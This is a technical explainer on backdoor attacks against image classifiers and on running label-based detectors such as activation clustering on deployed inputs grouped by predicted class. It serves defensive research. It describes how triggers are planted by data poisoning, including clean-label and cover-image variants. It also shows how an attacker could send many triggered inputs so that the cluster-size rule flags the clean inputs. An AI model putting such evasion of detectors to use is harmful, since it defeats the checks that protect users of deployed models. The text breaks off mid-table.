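# Running label-based backdoor detectors on deployed inputs with predicted labels

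## Backdoors, labels and the two places to look for them

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model. The model handles ordinary inputs correctly, but outputs a class the attacker chose when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Research on backdoors has focused on image classifiers, neural networks that assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. The best-studied way to plant a backdoor is data poisoning, where the attacker adds a few altered examples to the data that someone else uses to train the network.

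Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg published the first attack of this kind in *BadNets* (2017). They trained a street-sign detector on poisoned data, then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign and photographed it. The detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

In *STRIP*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) took 50,000 training images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and stamped a nine-pixel square, about 1% of the image, in the bottom right corner of 600 of them. They changed the label of all 600 to 7 and trained a network in the usual way. It classified 98.86% of unstamped test digits correctly, slightly more than the 98.62% for a network trained on clean data. When they stamped the square on test digits, the network output 7 for 99.86% of them, whatever the digit was. The attack needs no change to the training procedure, because the square goes with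 the label 7 in the poisoned data, so a network that uses the square makes fewer training errors than one that ignores it.

Class 7 is the target class here, and any image with the square is a triggered input, whether or not the model outputs 7. Two numbers describe how well the attack worked. Clean accuracy is the fraction of trigger-free inputs that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate is the fraction of triggered inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target class.

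The words "from other classes" matter when the attack success rate is low. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) excludes images of the target class, whereas the formula in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the whole test set. Under the second formula, a digit reader with no backdoor would have an attack success rate of about 10%, because it puts genuine sevens in class 7 with or without a square.

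High clean accuracy also makes a backdoor hard to notice. A customer who checks a purchased model on held-out images measures only clean accuracy. In Gu and colleagues' single-target digit attacks, the error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a model trained without a backdoor.

### How detectors work and how researchers score them

Most of the detectors relevant here use the network's hidden-layer activations. A network computes its answer in layers, and the vector of activations that a hidden layer produces for an input is that input's representation. Researchers usually take the last hidden layer, because the class scores are computed directly from it. A backdoored network may label both a real 7 and an 8 stamped with a square as 7, but the stamped 8 should still activate some of the features of an 8, plus whatever the network has learned about the square.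 The hope is that the two kinds of image therefore have distinguishable representations.

A detector turns this (or some other clue) into a suspicion score for each input and flags every input that scores above a threshold. The true positive rate is the fraction of triggered inputs it flags, and the false positive rate is the fraction of clean inputs it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both rates. Gao and colleagues tested their own detector, also named STRIP, on the digit model above. It missed 0.75% of triggered digits at a false positive rate of 3%, and 1.85% at a false positive rate of 1%.

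Researchers compare detectors without fixing a threshold by reporting the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots true positive rate against false positive rate. It equals the probability that the detector scores a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 50% is no better than chance and 100% is perfect separation.

AUROC does not reflect how rare triggered inputs are, which can be a serious omission for a deployed system. Suppose an excellent detector catches every triggered input with a false positive rate of 1%. If one input in a thousand carries the trigger, then 100,000 inputs yield 100 correct alarms and 999 false ones. *DetectViT* (2026), a detector for vision transformers (a newer family of image networks), uses test data in which 5% of inputs carry a trigger by default. At that share, the same hypothetical detector would raise 5,000 correct alarms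 and 950 false ones, and would look far more useful.

### Cleaning a training set and screening a deployed model

A defender can look for triggers in the training data or in the inputs that reach the finished model. (One can also audit the model by itself. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) does this with random noise and no data at all, but an audit of that sort says which model is bad and perhaps which class is the target, and leaves open which inputs carry the trigger.)

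A defender cleaning a training set has all of it at once, with a label for every example. This defender normally trains the network too, so they can inspect its internals, and no user is waiting for an answer. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls removing poisoned samples before training "training data sanitization". Detectors that rely on representations need a trained network, so the defender trains on the suspect data, inspects the result, removes the suspicious examples and trains again. The two classic methods both work this way. They are activation clustering, from Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, and spectral signatures, from Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*. Neither needs a clean reference set, meaning a small collection of trusted, correctly labelled examples.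 Chen and colleagues presented this as their main advance over earlier work.

The defender of a deployed model usually has less to work with. Whoever built the model may have kept the training data, and Gao and colleagues point out that a builder who is also the attacker is unlikely to hand over the poisoned part. The defender is left with the model and a stream of unlabelled inputs, and access to the model varies a great deal. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*, compared what seven detectors for this setting require. Three need the network's internals and clean data. STRIP needs the class probabilities and some clean images, while their own method needs only the predicted class, which may be all that a customer of a remote service receives.

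*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 defences, describes access to a clean reference set as a standard assumption in the literature. Running time is a tighter constraint. On a traffic-sign network, STRIP added about 6.1 milliseconds to a prediction that took 4.6, more than doubling the time per prediction.

The two settings differ most in the consequences of a mistake. During cleaning, a false alarm deletes one good training example, and a network can lose surprisingly many of those with little effect on its accuracy. The spectral-signatures algorithm takes an upper bound on the number of poisoned examples and deletes one and a half times that many from every class, because the defender does not know which class is the target. Tran and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 small training images in each of ten classes. With 250 poisoned images, the rule deletes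 375 per class, or 3,750 in all, and at least 3,500 of those are clean. That is 7% of the clean data, yet the retrained networks still reached 92% to 93% clean accuracy, about the same as a network trained on the original clean data. Perhaps for this reason, early researchers paid little attention to false alarms. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019), a review of defences, criticises a training-set detector of this design because its developers never reported how many clean examples it rejects.

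Cleaning a training set can also work when the detector misses some poisoned images. In one run that Tran and colleagues report, 57 of the 250 poisoned images remained after cleaning. These were too few to reinstall the backdoor, and retraining cut the attack success rate from 74.2% to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a network trained without the trigger.

Detection errors are harder to tolerate once the model is in use than when cleaning a training set. A false alarm denies service to a legitimate user, as when a face-recognition gate stays shut, or makes a car discard a genuine road sign. These errors continue for as long as the system runs, in proportion to its traffic. A miss lets an attack succeed. A correct alarm, however, catches the attacker in the act, and *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors, without the Training Set* (2019) counts the chance to identify the attacker as an advantage of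 detection at this stage. Because a false positive rate that would go unnoticed in training-set cleaning can make a screening system unusable, that rate must be reassessed before results from cleaning are applied to deployment.

### Given label, true class and predicted label

Activation clustering and spectral signatures both sort examples by label and then look for an unusual subgroup within each class. Deployed inputs have no labels, so the obvious fix is to sort them by the class the model predicts. Judging this fix requires distinguishing three things that the word "label" often refers to.

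The given label is the one stored with a training example. The true class is what the image actually shows. The predicted label is the class that the deployed, possibly backdoored, model outputs. For most clean images all three agree, and the interesting cases are those where they come apart. In the digit example, with 7 as the target class:

| Image | Given label | True class | Predicted label |
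|---|---|---|---|
| Clean 8 in the training set | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Poisoned 8 in the training set | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Clean 8 at deployment | none | 8 | 8 |
| 8 with the square at deployment, backdoor works | none | 8 | 7 |
| 8 with the square at deployment, backdoor fails | none | 8 | 8 |
| Clean 9 at deployment, misread | none | 9 | 7 |

Papers on backdoors use "ground truth" for two different labels, so it is ambiguous to say that a deployed model's defender lacks it. Gu and colleagues set the "ground truth label" of each poisoned image to suit the attacker's goals, so in their usage the ground truth for a stamped 8 is 7. *SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023), a paper on screening deployed models, uses the phrase for what the image really shows, which in this example is 8.

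Training-set detectors group examples by their given label, without access to the true class. For a poisoned example, the given label is usually the one the attacker chose, and the detectors depend on this. If an attacker stamps a trigger on some eights and labels them as sevens, those images appear among the sevens as a minority that does not belong.

If the defender knew the true class of every deployed input, sorting by it would put the stamped eights with the other eights and the stamped threes with the other threes. The target class, where a training-set detector searches for stamped inputs, would contain hardly any. But the defender would not need such a detector, because an 8 that the model reads as a 7 is already suspicious. The defender would only have to tell backdoor cases from ordinary misreadings.

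Deployed inputs lack a given label, but the predicted label is a natural substitute. When the backdoor works, the model predicts the target class for a triggered input, which is the same label the attacker gave the poisoned training examples. In the digit model, this happens for 99.86% of stamped test images. The predicted label is a poor substitute in the last two rows of the table, where the backdoor fails or the model misclassifies a clean image.

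The "usually" above allows for clean-label attacks, in which the attacker controls the training examples but not their labels. NIST gives malware as an example, where an attacker can submit files to a threat-intelligence platform but anti-virus software labels them. With images, the attacker typically adds the trigger to ones that already belong to the target class, so even poisoned examples have correct labels. At deployment, the attacker still adds the trigger to images of other classes, so the model still classifies a triggered 8 as a 7. There is little evidence on such attacks. Abad and colleagues found that the vast majority of defences had been tested only against attacks that change the labels, and that over 73% of the evaluations used MNIST or CIFAR-10.

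Some detectors avoid the substitution because they perturb the input and need no label. STRIP blends the input with other images and SCALE-UP multiplies its pixel values, and both treat an unchanged prediction as a sign of a trigger. They are weak where their shared assumption fails, which is that triggers survive these changes while ordinary image content does not. When Guo and colleagues compared detectors on CIFAR-10, STRIP reached an AUROC of 98.9% against the patch triggers of *BadNets* but only 47.5%, slightly worse than chance, against WaNet, an attack whose trigger is a faint warping of the whole image. Such results are a reason to ask whether label-based detectors can also work on deployed inputs, since they examine representations and don't assume that triggers survive blending.

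## What a group of inputs with the same predicted label contains

To run activation clustering or spectral signatures on a deployed model, a defender collects a batch of inputs and sorts them into predicted-class groups, each containing all the inputs that the model assigns to one class. The group for the attacker's target class, called the target group below, takes the place of the training set's poisoned class.

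The predicted label is a good stand-in for the training label whenever the backdoor works, because eights stamped with the trigger are then grouped with the sevens, as they were in the training set. If the trigger did not move images into the target class, that group would contain no stamped images to detect, but the attack would also have failed.

In *Enhancing Backdoor Attacks with Multi-Level MMD Regularization*, Xia, Niu and colleagues (2021) sorted clean and triggered test images by the backdoored model's prediction. They looked mainly at the target class, because a well-trained backdoored model assigns almost all triggered inputs to it. Their CIFAR-10 models had an average attack success rate of 99.3%. They also considered it reasonable to run detectors designed for training data on test data.

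Sorting helps only if triggered inputs also look different from the clean inputs in the same group. Xia and colleagues measured this on test images too. They compared the distance between the representations of triggered and clean inputs in the target group with the distance from the target class to the nearest other clean class. They tested 96 combinations of four kinds of trigger, four network designs, two image collections and three layers. In 67 of them, the distance between triggered and clean inputs was larger than the distance between classes on all three distance measures used. This was true of all 48 combinations on CelebA, a collection of faces, but only 19 of 48 on CIFAR-10. In the four weakest cases, the triggered inputs were closer than the nearest other class on every measure. All four came from the last hidden layer of CIFAR-10 networks, which is the layer detectors usually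 use.

Some researchers group inputs by predicted label even when they have stored labels. *Backdoor Attacks Against Incremental Learners* (2023), a study of networks that learn a series of tasks, applied activation clustering to training data grouped by the network's predictions. With 5% of the training images poisoned, the two clusters in the target class nearly matched the actual split between clean and poisoned images. Using predicted rather than stored labels probably makes little difference on training data, because a network usually reproduces the labels it was trained on. It makes more mistakes on new inputs, and those mistakes change which inputs end up in each group.

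### The members of the target group

Tran and colleagues describe a poisoned training class as two populations, a large one of clean, correctly labelled inputs and a small one of corrupted, mislabelled inputs. The target group at deployment has three:

- clean inputs that the model classifies correctly (real sevens)
- clean inputs that the model misclassifies into the target class (an untidy 9 that it reads as 7)
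- triggered inputs on which the backdoor works (stamped eights that it reads as 7)

The group now also contains misread nines. Like the stamped eights, they are images of one digit labeled as another, so a detector may confuse the misread nines with the stamped eights.

The group of inputs predicted as the target class does not include triggered inputs on which the backdoor fails. The model usually assigns these to their true class, so they are spread thinly across the other groups, where a search for an odd subgroup is unlikely to find them. Whether this counts as a miss depends on the defender's goal. *BaDExpert* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2023) aims to detect only the triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class, but a defender who wants to identify attackers would also want to catch the failures.

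An attacker can deliberately design a trigger that fails on many images. *Demon in the Variant* (2019) describes an attack whose trigger works on images from a single source class. The attacker poisons some images from that class in the usual way, then adds "cover images", which carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. In a traffic-sign experiment where cover images made up 1% of the training set, the model sent 98% of triggered source-class images to the target class and misclassified only 4.7% of triggered images from other classes. An attacker who knows this will add the trigger only to source-class images, so the success rate on those images is the one that matters for the target group.

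### The triggered share of the group

The sizes of the three populations can be calculated from the triggered share of the batch p, the attack success rate s, the clean accuracy a and the number of classes C. Assume that the clean inputs come from C equally common classes, that the attacker adds the trigger only to images from classes other than the target, and that the model's errors on clean inputs are spread evenly over the wrong classes.

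Successful triggered inputs then make up a fraction ps of the batch, all of it in the target group. Correctly classified clean inputs from the target class contribute (1 − p)a/C. Each of the other C − 1 classes loses a fraction 1 − a of its clean inputs to errors, and one in C − 1 of those errors lands in the target group, which adds (1 − p)(1 − a)/C. The two clean terms sum to (1 − p)/C, so

triggered share of the target group = ps / (ps + (1 − p)/C)

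Clean accuracy cancels out because the target class gains as many clean inputs through errors as it loses. It still determines how many of the clean members are errors. For ten classes, a clean accuracy of 94% and an attack success rate of 95%, a batch of 100,000 inputs gives the following target groups:

| Triggered share of batch | Successful triggered inputs | Clean errors | Correct clean inputs | Triggered share of group | Clean-error share of group |
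|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95 | 599 | 9,391 | 0.9% | 5.9% |
| 1% | 950 | 594 | 9,306 | 8.8% | 5.5% |
| 10% | 9,500 | 540 | 8,460 | 51.4% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 47,500 | 300 | 4,700 | 90.5% | 0.6% |

When p is small, the triggered share of the group is roughly C times ps. Sorting therefore concentrates the triggered inputs almost tenfold here, which is its main benefit to a defender. It does not concentrate the 50 failed triggered inputs in the 1% batch. They are spread over nine other groups of about 9,900 inputs each, with five or six per group.

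The number of clean errors hardly changes between the first two rows, while the number of triggered inputs falls by a factor of ten. The errors outnumber the triggered inputs when the triggered share of the batch is below about 0.6%, and by more than six to one when it is 0.1%.

The number of triggered inputs in a group matters as well as their share. SCAn, the detector that *Demon in the Variant* introduces, needs about 50 triggered images before it reliably detects further ones. If 0.1% of inputs carry the trigger, a defender would have to collect nearly 53,000 inputs to get 50 with a successful trigger into the target group.

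The share of misclassified clean inputs in the target group varies widely between real models. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports the figures needed for the formula on several image collections. Its backdoored traffic-sign model had 43 classes, a clean accuracy of 99.2% and an attack success rate of 99.7%. If 0.1% of inputs were triggered and the classes were equally common, the model's target group would be 4.1% triggered inputs and 0.8% misclassified clean inputs. The paper's model for 100 classes of ImageNet, a large photo collection, had a clean accuracy of 83.5%. Under the same assumptions, its target group would be 9.1% triggered inputs and 15% misclassified clean inputs. Having more classes raises the share of triggered inputs in the target group, but it doesn't reduce the share of errors among the clean ones.

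The formula assumes equal classes and evenly spread errors, and neither assumption is very realistic. A defender can drop both by replacing 1/C, the fraction of clean inputs that the model assigns to the target class, with a measured value. For example, an attacker might target a person who accounts for one in a thousand clean images at a face-recognition gate. If 0.1% of the batch is triggered and the attack success rate is again 95%, almost half of the images labeled as that person are triggered.

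The assumption of a single target class matters more. Ma and colleagues also consider an all-to-all attack, in which the trigger moves every class to the next one, so a stamped 3 is classified as a 4. Sorting by predicted label then spreads the triggered inputs across all the groups instead of concentrating them in one. If the attacker stamps all classes equally often, the triggered share of every group is about the same as that of the whole batch, 1% in the example instead of 8.8% with a single target class.

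### When triggered inputs become the majority

Detectors for training data tend to assume that poisoned examples are a minority of their class. In the target group, triggered inputs outnumber clean ones once ps exceeds (1 − p)/C. If the backdoor always works (s = 1), this happens when p exceeds 1/(C + 1), which means more than one triggered input for every C clean ones. The threshold is this low because only one in C clean inputs belongs to the target class.

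The threshold above which triggered inputs make up most of the target group is 9.1% of the batch for 10 classes, 2.3% for 43 and 0.1% for 1,000. With 1,000 classes, the target group can therefore be mostly triggered even when 99.8% of the batch is clean.

The same arithmetic applies to training sets, with s = 1 because the attacker chooses the labels. Poison rates there are usually low. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) uses rates of 0.1%, 0.3% and 1% as examples. At 1% and ten classes, about 9% of the target class is poisoned. In some experiments, the poisoned share of the target class is much closer to the threshold than you would expect from the overall poison rate. Xia and colleagues added one poisoned image for every ten clean ones, which on CIFAR-10 makes the target class exactly half poisoned. *Demon in the Variant*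 poisoned 2% of a traffic-sign training set with 43 classes, which would make the target class 47% poisoned if all classes were the same size.

An attacker has good reasons to poison only a small share of a training set, because many mislabelled images are easier to notice than a few, and the attacker can often alter only a small part of the data. Neither reason limits how many triggered inputs the attacker sends to a deployed model. The share of triggered inputs can also change sharply between batches. It can be zero for months, then rise to nearly all inputs while a camera faces a stop sign with a sticker on it.

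Test sets in the literature often have a high share of triggered inputs. *Demon in the Variant* tested SCAn on a stream of 4,000 images, half of them triggered. With ten equal classes and a backdoor that always works, the target group contains 2,000 triggered inputs and 200 clean ones. With 43 classes, the number of clean inputs drops to about 47. SCAn also holds 1,000 clean images for comparison, which reduces the imbalance. Xia and colleagues tested detectors with as many triggered inputs as clean ones. When most of a group is triggered, a rule that treats the smaller cluster as the poisoned one would flag the clean inputs. So a good test result at 50% triggered inputs is weak evidence that a detector will work at 0.1%, and the detector may need different settings for each.

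### Grouping, comparing and checking

How much the group's composition matters depends on how the detector uses the label. Qi and colleagues define a detector of poisoned training examples as a function of an input x and its label y. Their analysis covers only the cleaning of training sets. At deployment there is no y, so the defender instead uses F(x), the class the model predicts for x. Detectors use the label in three ways.

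Activation clustering and spectral signatures group inputs by label. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (2026) combines the two methods. It collects the representations of all training samples labelled with one class, measures how far each lies from the class average along the direction of greatest variation, and converts that distance into a rank within the class. It separately splits the class into two clusters. Both steps score an input by comparing it with the rest of its group, so one wrong label also affects the scores of other inputs. The share of triggered inputs in the group matters most for detectors of this kind.

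Other detectors use the label to choose a reference class. Ma and colleagues' detector, Beatrix, keeps a small set of clean reference images, 30 per class in their main experiments. If the model predicts 7 for an input, Beatrix compares the input's representation with those of the clean 7s and flags the input if it is an outlier. TED, which *TED-LaST* (2025) extends, makes a similar comparison at every layer by ranking how close the input is to samples of its predicted class. Once the reference data are fixed, an input's score does not depend on the rest of the batch, so the defender can screen inputs one at a time. If the model predicts the wrong class for an input, the detector compares that input with the wrong reference class, but the other inputs' scores do not change.

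SCAn estimates the normal variation within a class from clean images, but it also adds each incoming image to the class predicted for it and checks again whether that class contains two subgroups. Its results therefore depend on earlier inputs with the same label.

The remaining detectors compare the label with another model's output. BaDExpert, from Xie and colleagues, measures a second model's confidence in the class the deployed model has predicted. The second model is built to keep the backdoor but lose most of its ability to do the normal task, so high confidence is suspicious. Qi and colleagues apply the same idea to training data. They train a model to fail on clean examples, and flag a training example if the model's prediction still matches the example's given label.

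Qi and colleagues' test compares an input's given label with a model's prediction. If a defender replaced the given label with that same model's prediction, the two would always agree and the test would flag every input. The label being tested therefore has to come from the deployed model and the prediction it is compared with from another source, as in BaDExpert.

### Models that output no single class

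Grouping inputs by predicted label assumes that the model gives each input exactly one class. An object detector instead returns a list of boxes, each with a position and a class. For a street scene, the list may include four cars, two people and a stop sign, so the image has no single predicted label F(x) to group it by.

Backdoors in object detectors can do more than change an object's class. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes triggers that make a "ghost" object appear, make a real object vanish, or make the model misclassify every object in the image. The paper lists Beatrix and BaDExpert as incompatible with object detection.

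A defender could group predicted bounding boxes by label instead of grouping whole images. Boxes around nonexistent or misclassified objects would then join the group for the attacker's chosen class, much as an 8 stamped with the trigger joins the images predicted as 7. An object that the backdoor makes the detector miss has no box, so it has no predicted label and belongs to no group.

One way around this is to examine the model instead of individual inputs. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) counts the model's raw predictions per class on a prepared validation set, before the model discards overlapping boxes, and compares the counts with those expected from the training data. The method uses class counts in place of a single predicted label, but its result applies only to the model as a whole.

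Zhang and colleagues' own method, TRACE, does screen individual images. It blends an image with many backgrounds and measures how much the model's confidence in each detected object varies. A trigger tends to keep this confidence steady across backgrounds, so TRACE scores the image by the lowest variation among its objects, after excluding those that are naturally easy to recognise, such as stop signs.

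TRACE needs a second test for vanished objects. It pastes a small picture of an easily recognised object, such as a stop sign, at various places in the image. The model's confidence in the pasted sign drops sharply near a trigger that makes objects vanish, and recovers when the sign covers the trigger. The defender knows the sign's true class, so the test does not depend on the model detecting the missing object. With YOLO, a widely used object detector, on a standard collection of everyday scenes, TRACE reached an AUROC of 91.3% against ghost objects and 88.0% against vanishing ones.

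## Activation clustering on predicted classes

Activation clustering assumes that networks learn mainly the distinctions their training requires. A network trained on digits must separate eights from sevens, but it doesn't need to separate one style of 7 from another. Stamped eights labelled as sevens should therefore stay close to ordinary eights, while the real sevens form one group. Chen and colleagues checked this by merging sevens, eights and nines into a single class and adding stamped fours, fives and sixes to it. The stamped digits' representations lay near those of clean fours, fives and sixes. The sevens, eights and nines were much less distinct from one another, probably because the network never had to tell them apart.

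### The algorithm for training data

The original procedure has six steps:

1. Train a network on the untrusted data.
2. Pass every training example through the network and record the activations of the last hidden layer as a vector.
3. Sort the vectors by class.
4. Within each class, reduce every vector to ten numbers with independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions in which the data vary independently of one another.
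5. Split each class into two clusters with 2-means. This algorithm places two centres, assigns each vector to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the assignments stop changing.
6. Decide which clusters, if any, are poisoned.

The fourth step is necessary because 2-means relies on distances, which become less informative as the number of dimensions grows. Chen and colleagues got roughly equal results with six, ten and fourteen components. They found ICA more effective than principal component analysis (PCA), a simpler method that keeps the directions of greatest variation. But BackdoorBench, a public collection of attacks and defences, uses PCA.

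In the third step, Chen and colleagues sort the activations by the examples' labels in the text, but by the class the network predicts in the pseudocode. Sorting by predicted label was therefore already part of the published algorithm, though on training data the two versions should give nearly the same groups.

Software documentation can be just as ambiguous. TrojanVision's *training_filtering* page, which documents another public implementation, describes the method as processing "samples from each class" without specifying which label defines the class. A defender who reuses such code on deployed inputs has to check which label it uses.

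### Three ways to judge a cluster

2-means always returns two clusters, whether or not a class contains poisoned examples. Chen and colleagues proposed three rules for the last step.

Exclusionary reclassification removes a cluster from the training set, trains a new network on the rest and uses it to classify the removed examples. The score is the number of examples the new network assigns to their given label, divided by the number it assigns to the most common other class. The default threshold is 1. A cluster of real sevens should score well above 1. A cluster of eights stamped with the trigger and labelled 7 should score near 0, because the new network has not learned the trigger and classifies most of them as eights.

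The relative-size rule needs no retraining. If the defender believes an attacker can have poisoned at most some fraction of a class, the rule treats any cluster smaller than that fraction as suspicious. The rule works if clean classes split about evenly and poisoned classes split into a large clean cluster and a small poisoned one.

The silhouette score measures how well two clusters fit the data. Each example's score is its average distance to the other cluster minus its average distance to the rest of its own cluster, divided by the larger of the two. The average over all examples is close to 1 when the clusters are tight and far apart, and close to 0 when the split divides a single group of points. A high score suggests that the class is poisoned, and Chen and colleagues then treat the smaller cluster as the poisoned one.

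### The original results

Chen and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews. In the digit experiment, images with the trigger were labelled as the next digit, so all ten classes contained poisoned images. With 10% of the data poisoned, clustering reached an F1 score of 99.96%. F1 is high only if the detector finds most of the poisoned examples and raises few false alarms. The same procedure applied to the raw pixels reached 15.8%, so the result depends heavily on the network's representation of the images.

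The clusters matched the true split exactly on traffic signs and on film reviews, where the trigger was the signature "travelerthehorse" at the end of a review. Accuracy stayed at 99.9% or higher with merged classes and with triggers from several source classes.

These conditions were easy by later standards because the triggers were conspicuous and poisoned examples made up roughly 10% to 33% of a class. On traffic signs, Chen and colleagues could not plant a working backdoor with 10% or less of the target class poisoned, so they had no backdoor to detect at those levels.

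Of the three rules, tested on poisoned and clean versions of ten classes, exclusionary reclassification did best, with scores of at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.5 for clean ones. Silhouette scores overlapped, ranging from 0.09 to 0.33 for poisoned classes and from 0.07 to 0.11 for clean ones. Cluster sizes also overlapped, with the poisoned warning-sign class splitting 29/71 and the clean class of fours splitting 30/70.

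### The form for deployed inputs

Most of the algorithm carries over to a deployed model. The first step is unnecessary because the network already exists. The defender records the last-hidden-layer activations for a batch of inputs, then runs ICA and 2-means within each predicted-class group. This requires access to the hidden layer and a large enough batch, but not the true classes or the original training data. A batch of 1,000 inputs to a 43-class model leaves about 23 per group on average, which is very few for estimating ten components.

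Judging the clusters is difficult, and exclusionary reclassification, the rule that did best on training data, is the hardest to apply to deployed inputs. It removes examples from the training set, but deployed inputs were never in that set. The defender could instead train a new network on the batch without the suspected cluster, using the old model's predictions as labels. This requires a new network for every suspected cluster, and the labels include the old model's mistakes. If many triggered inputs remain in the rest of the batch, the new network may also learn the backdoor.

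A separate network trained on trusted, labelled data would avoid these problems, but it could check each input individually, so the defender would no longer need the clusters.

Visual inspection transfers better to deployed inputs. Chen and colleagues suggest showing the user a mosaic of the images in each cluster, or their average. In the traffic-sign experiment, the mosaic for one cluster labelled as speed limits showed stop signs with a sticker on them. Someone looking at deployed inputs could recognise this just as easily, whatever the size of the cluster. However, inspection takes time and raises privacy concerns, and a faint warping of the whole image would be much harder to notice than a sticker.

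### When the size rule reverses

The relative-size and silhouette rules need only the labels used to sort the inputs, so a defender can compute both on a deployed batch. But both rules treat the smaller cluster as suspicious. For the silhouette rule, Chen and colleagues explicitly assume that the attacker cannot poison more than half of the data. With ten equally common classes and a backdoor that always works, triggered inputs become the majority of the group predicted as the target class once they exceed 9.1% of the batch.

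The reversal is gradual. TrojanVision's relative-size rule flags clusters that hold less than 35% of a class by default. Suppose that 2-means separates triggered from clean inputs perfectly, there are ten equal classes and the attack success rate is 95%. The rule then behaves as follows:

| Triggered share of batch | Triggered share of target group | Cluster that the rule flags |
|---|---|---|
| below 5.4% | below 35% | triggered inputs |
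| 5.4% to 16.4% | 35% to 65% | neither |
| above 16.4% | above 65% | clean inputs |

In the middle range, the group splits roughly in half, which the rule treats as the sign of a clean class. Above 16.4%, the defender rejects genuine sevens and accepts every triggered input that the model classifies as a 7, which is worse than having no detector. An attacker who knows the rule could cause this deliberately by sending more triggered inputs.

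Flagging the larger cluster instead would flag clean inputs when 1% of the batch is triggered, because clean inputs then form the larger cluster, with about 91% of the target group. The triggered share is unknown and changes between batches, so always flagging the smaller cluster or always flagging the larger one is unsafe.

The defender needs evidence other than cluster size. TrojanVision includes a rule that flags clusters far from the centre of their own class. This rule could work at deployment if the centre is computed from trusted images, but a centre computed from the batch moves towards the triggered inputs as they become more common. A simpler option is to add a few trusted sevens to the group before clustering and see which cluster they join. Either way, the defender needs a clean reference set and loses the main advantage that Chen and colleagues claimed for their method.

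### Triggered groups that are too small

A very low triggered share causes a different problem, because 2-means may not find the triggered inputs at all. The algorithm looks for the split that most reduces the squared distances between vectors and their cluster centres. Suppose a subgroup makes up a fraction q of the group and its centre lies at a distance d from the centre of the rest. Splitting it off reduces the average squared distance by q(1 − q)d². Cutting a single bell-shaped cloud through the middle reduces it by about 0.64σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the cloud in its widest direction. 2-means therefore tends to isolate the subgroup only if

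q(1 − q)d² > 0.64σ²

At q = 10%, about the lowest share in the original experiments, the subgroup must be at least 2.7 standard deviations away. If 0.1% of a ten-class batch carries the trigger, q is about 0.9% and the required distance rises to 8.4 standard deviations. When the triggered inputs are closer than that, 2-means will probably split the clean sevens in half, with the triggered inputs scattered across both halves or hidden in one. These figures are only a rough guide, since ICA usually rescales its components to equal variance and real representations are not bell-shaped, but they suggest that near-perfect results at 10% are weak evidence that the method detects attacks at 1% or less.

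The formula is symmetrical, so it applies equally to a few clean inputs in a group that is mostly triggered.

### False alarms in clean classes

Most groups in a deployed batch contain no successful triggered inputs, and most batches probably contain none at all. Because 2-means still splits every group in two, the false positive rate depends on how reliably the last step rejects meaningless splits.

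Chen and colleagues' results for clean classes are a reason for concern. TrojanVision's default setting combines two of the rules, flagging a cluster only if the silhouette score is above 0.1 and the cluster holds less than 35% of the class. On the ten classes in the original experiments, this setting would not flag the clean class of fours, which splits 30/70 but has a silhouette score of 0.09. It would flag 30% of the clean merged class of sevens, eights and nines, which has the same split and a score of 0.11. It would also miss the poisoned warning signs, whose score is 0.09.

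A threshold for each class would help. In nine of the ten classes, the silhouette score was higher when the class was poisoned than when it was clean, and for warning signs the two scores were equal to two decimal places. Chen and colleagues recommend measuring the normal score on trusted data where possible. At deployment, the trusted data would also have to resemble current inputs. For example, a fleet of cars driving in its first snowfall will produce new subgroups in many classes without any attacker.

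Activation clustering flags whole clusters, so a false alarm on a clean class rejects up to half of the inputs that the model assigns to that class, or more if the defender flags the larger cluster.

### Predicted labels on training data

*Backdoor Attacks Against Incremental Learners*, which sorted training data by predicted label, is an intermediate case. Its network learned ten digit-reading tasks in sequence, each with the pixels shuffled differently. During the tenth task, the attacker added a checkerboard pattern to 3,000 training images (5% of the total) and labelled them all as 0. The researchers then reduced the activations in each predicted-class group to two dimensions with ICA and ran 2-means.

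The group predicted as 0 had the highest silhouette score, as expected. One of its clusters contained 3,021 images, of which 2,896 were poisoned. The method missed 104 poisoned images and flagged 125 clean ones, about 2% of the real zeros. The cluster's average image clearly showed the checkerboard.

This is good evidence that clustering still works when images are sorted by predicted class. It is weaker evidence about deployment, where the network makes more errors and the defender does not know how many images are poisoned. The decision rule needed that number because it looked for a cluster of about that size. The poisoned images also made up about a third of their group, which made them easy for 2-means to find.

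### Activation clustering as an input screen

Xie and colleagues ran activation clustering on test inputs as a baseline for their own detector, BaDExpert. They split the representations within each predicted class into two clusters, computed a silhouette score for each class, and flagged the larger cluster in the class with the highest score. The original method flags the smaller cluster. Flagging the larger one suits their test data, which contains clean images and triggered copies of them in about equal numbers. On CIFAR-10, this means that about 91% of the inputs predicted as the target class are triggered.

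They counted a flagged clean image as a classification error and a flagged triggered image as a failed attack. All figures below are percentages, averaged over three runs. GTSRB contains images of German traffic signs in 43 classes.

| Data and attack | AUROC | Attack success rate, before and after | Clean accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no attack | – | – | 94.1 → 87.8 |
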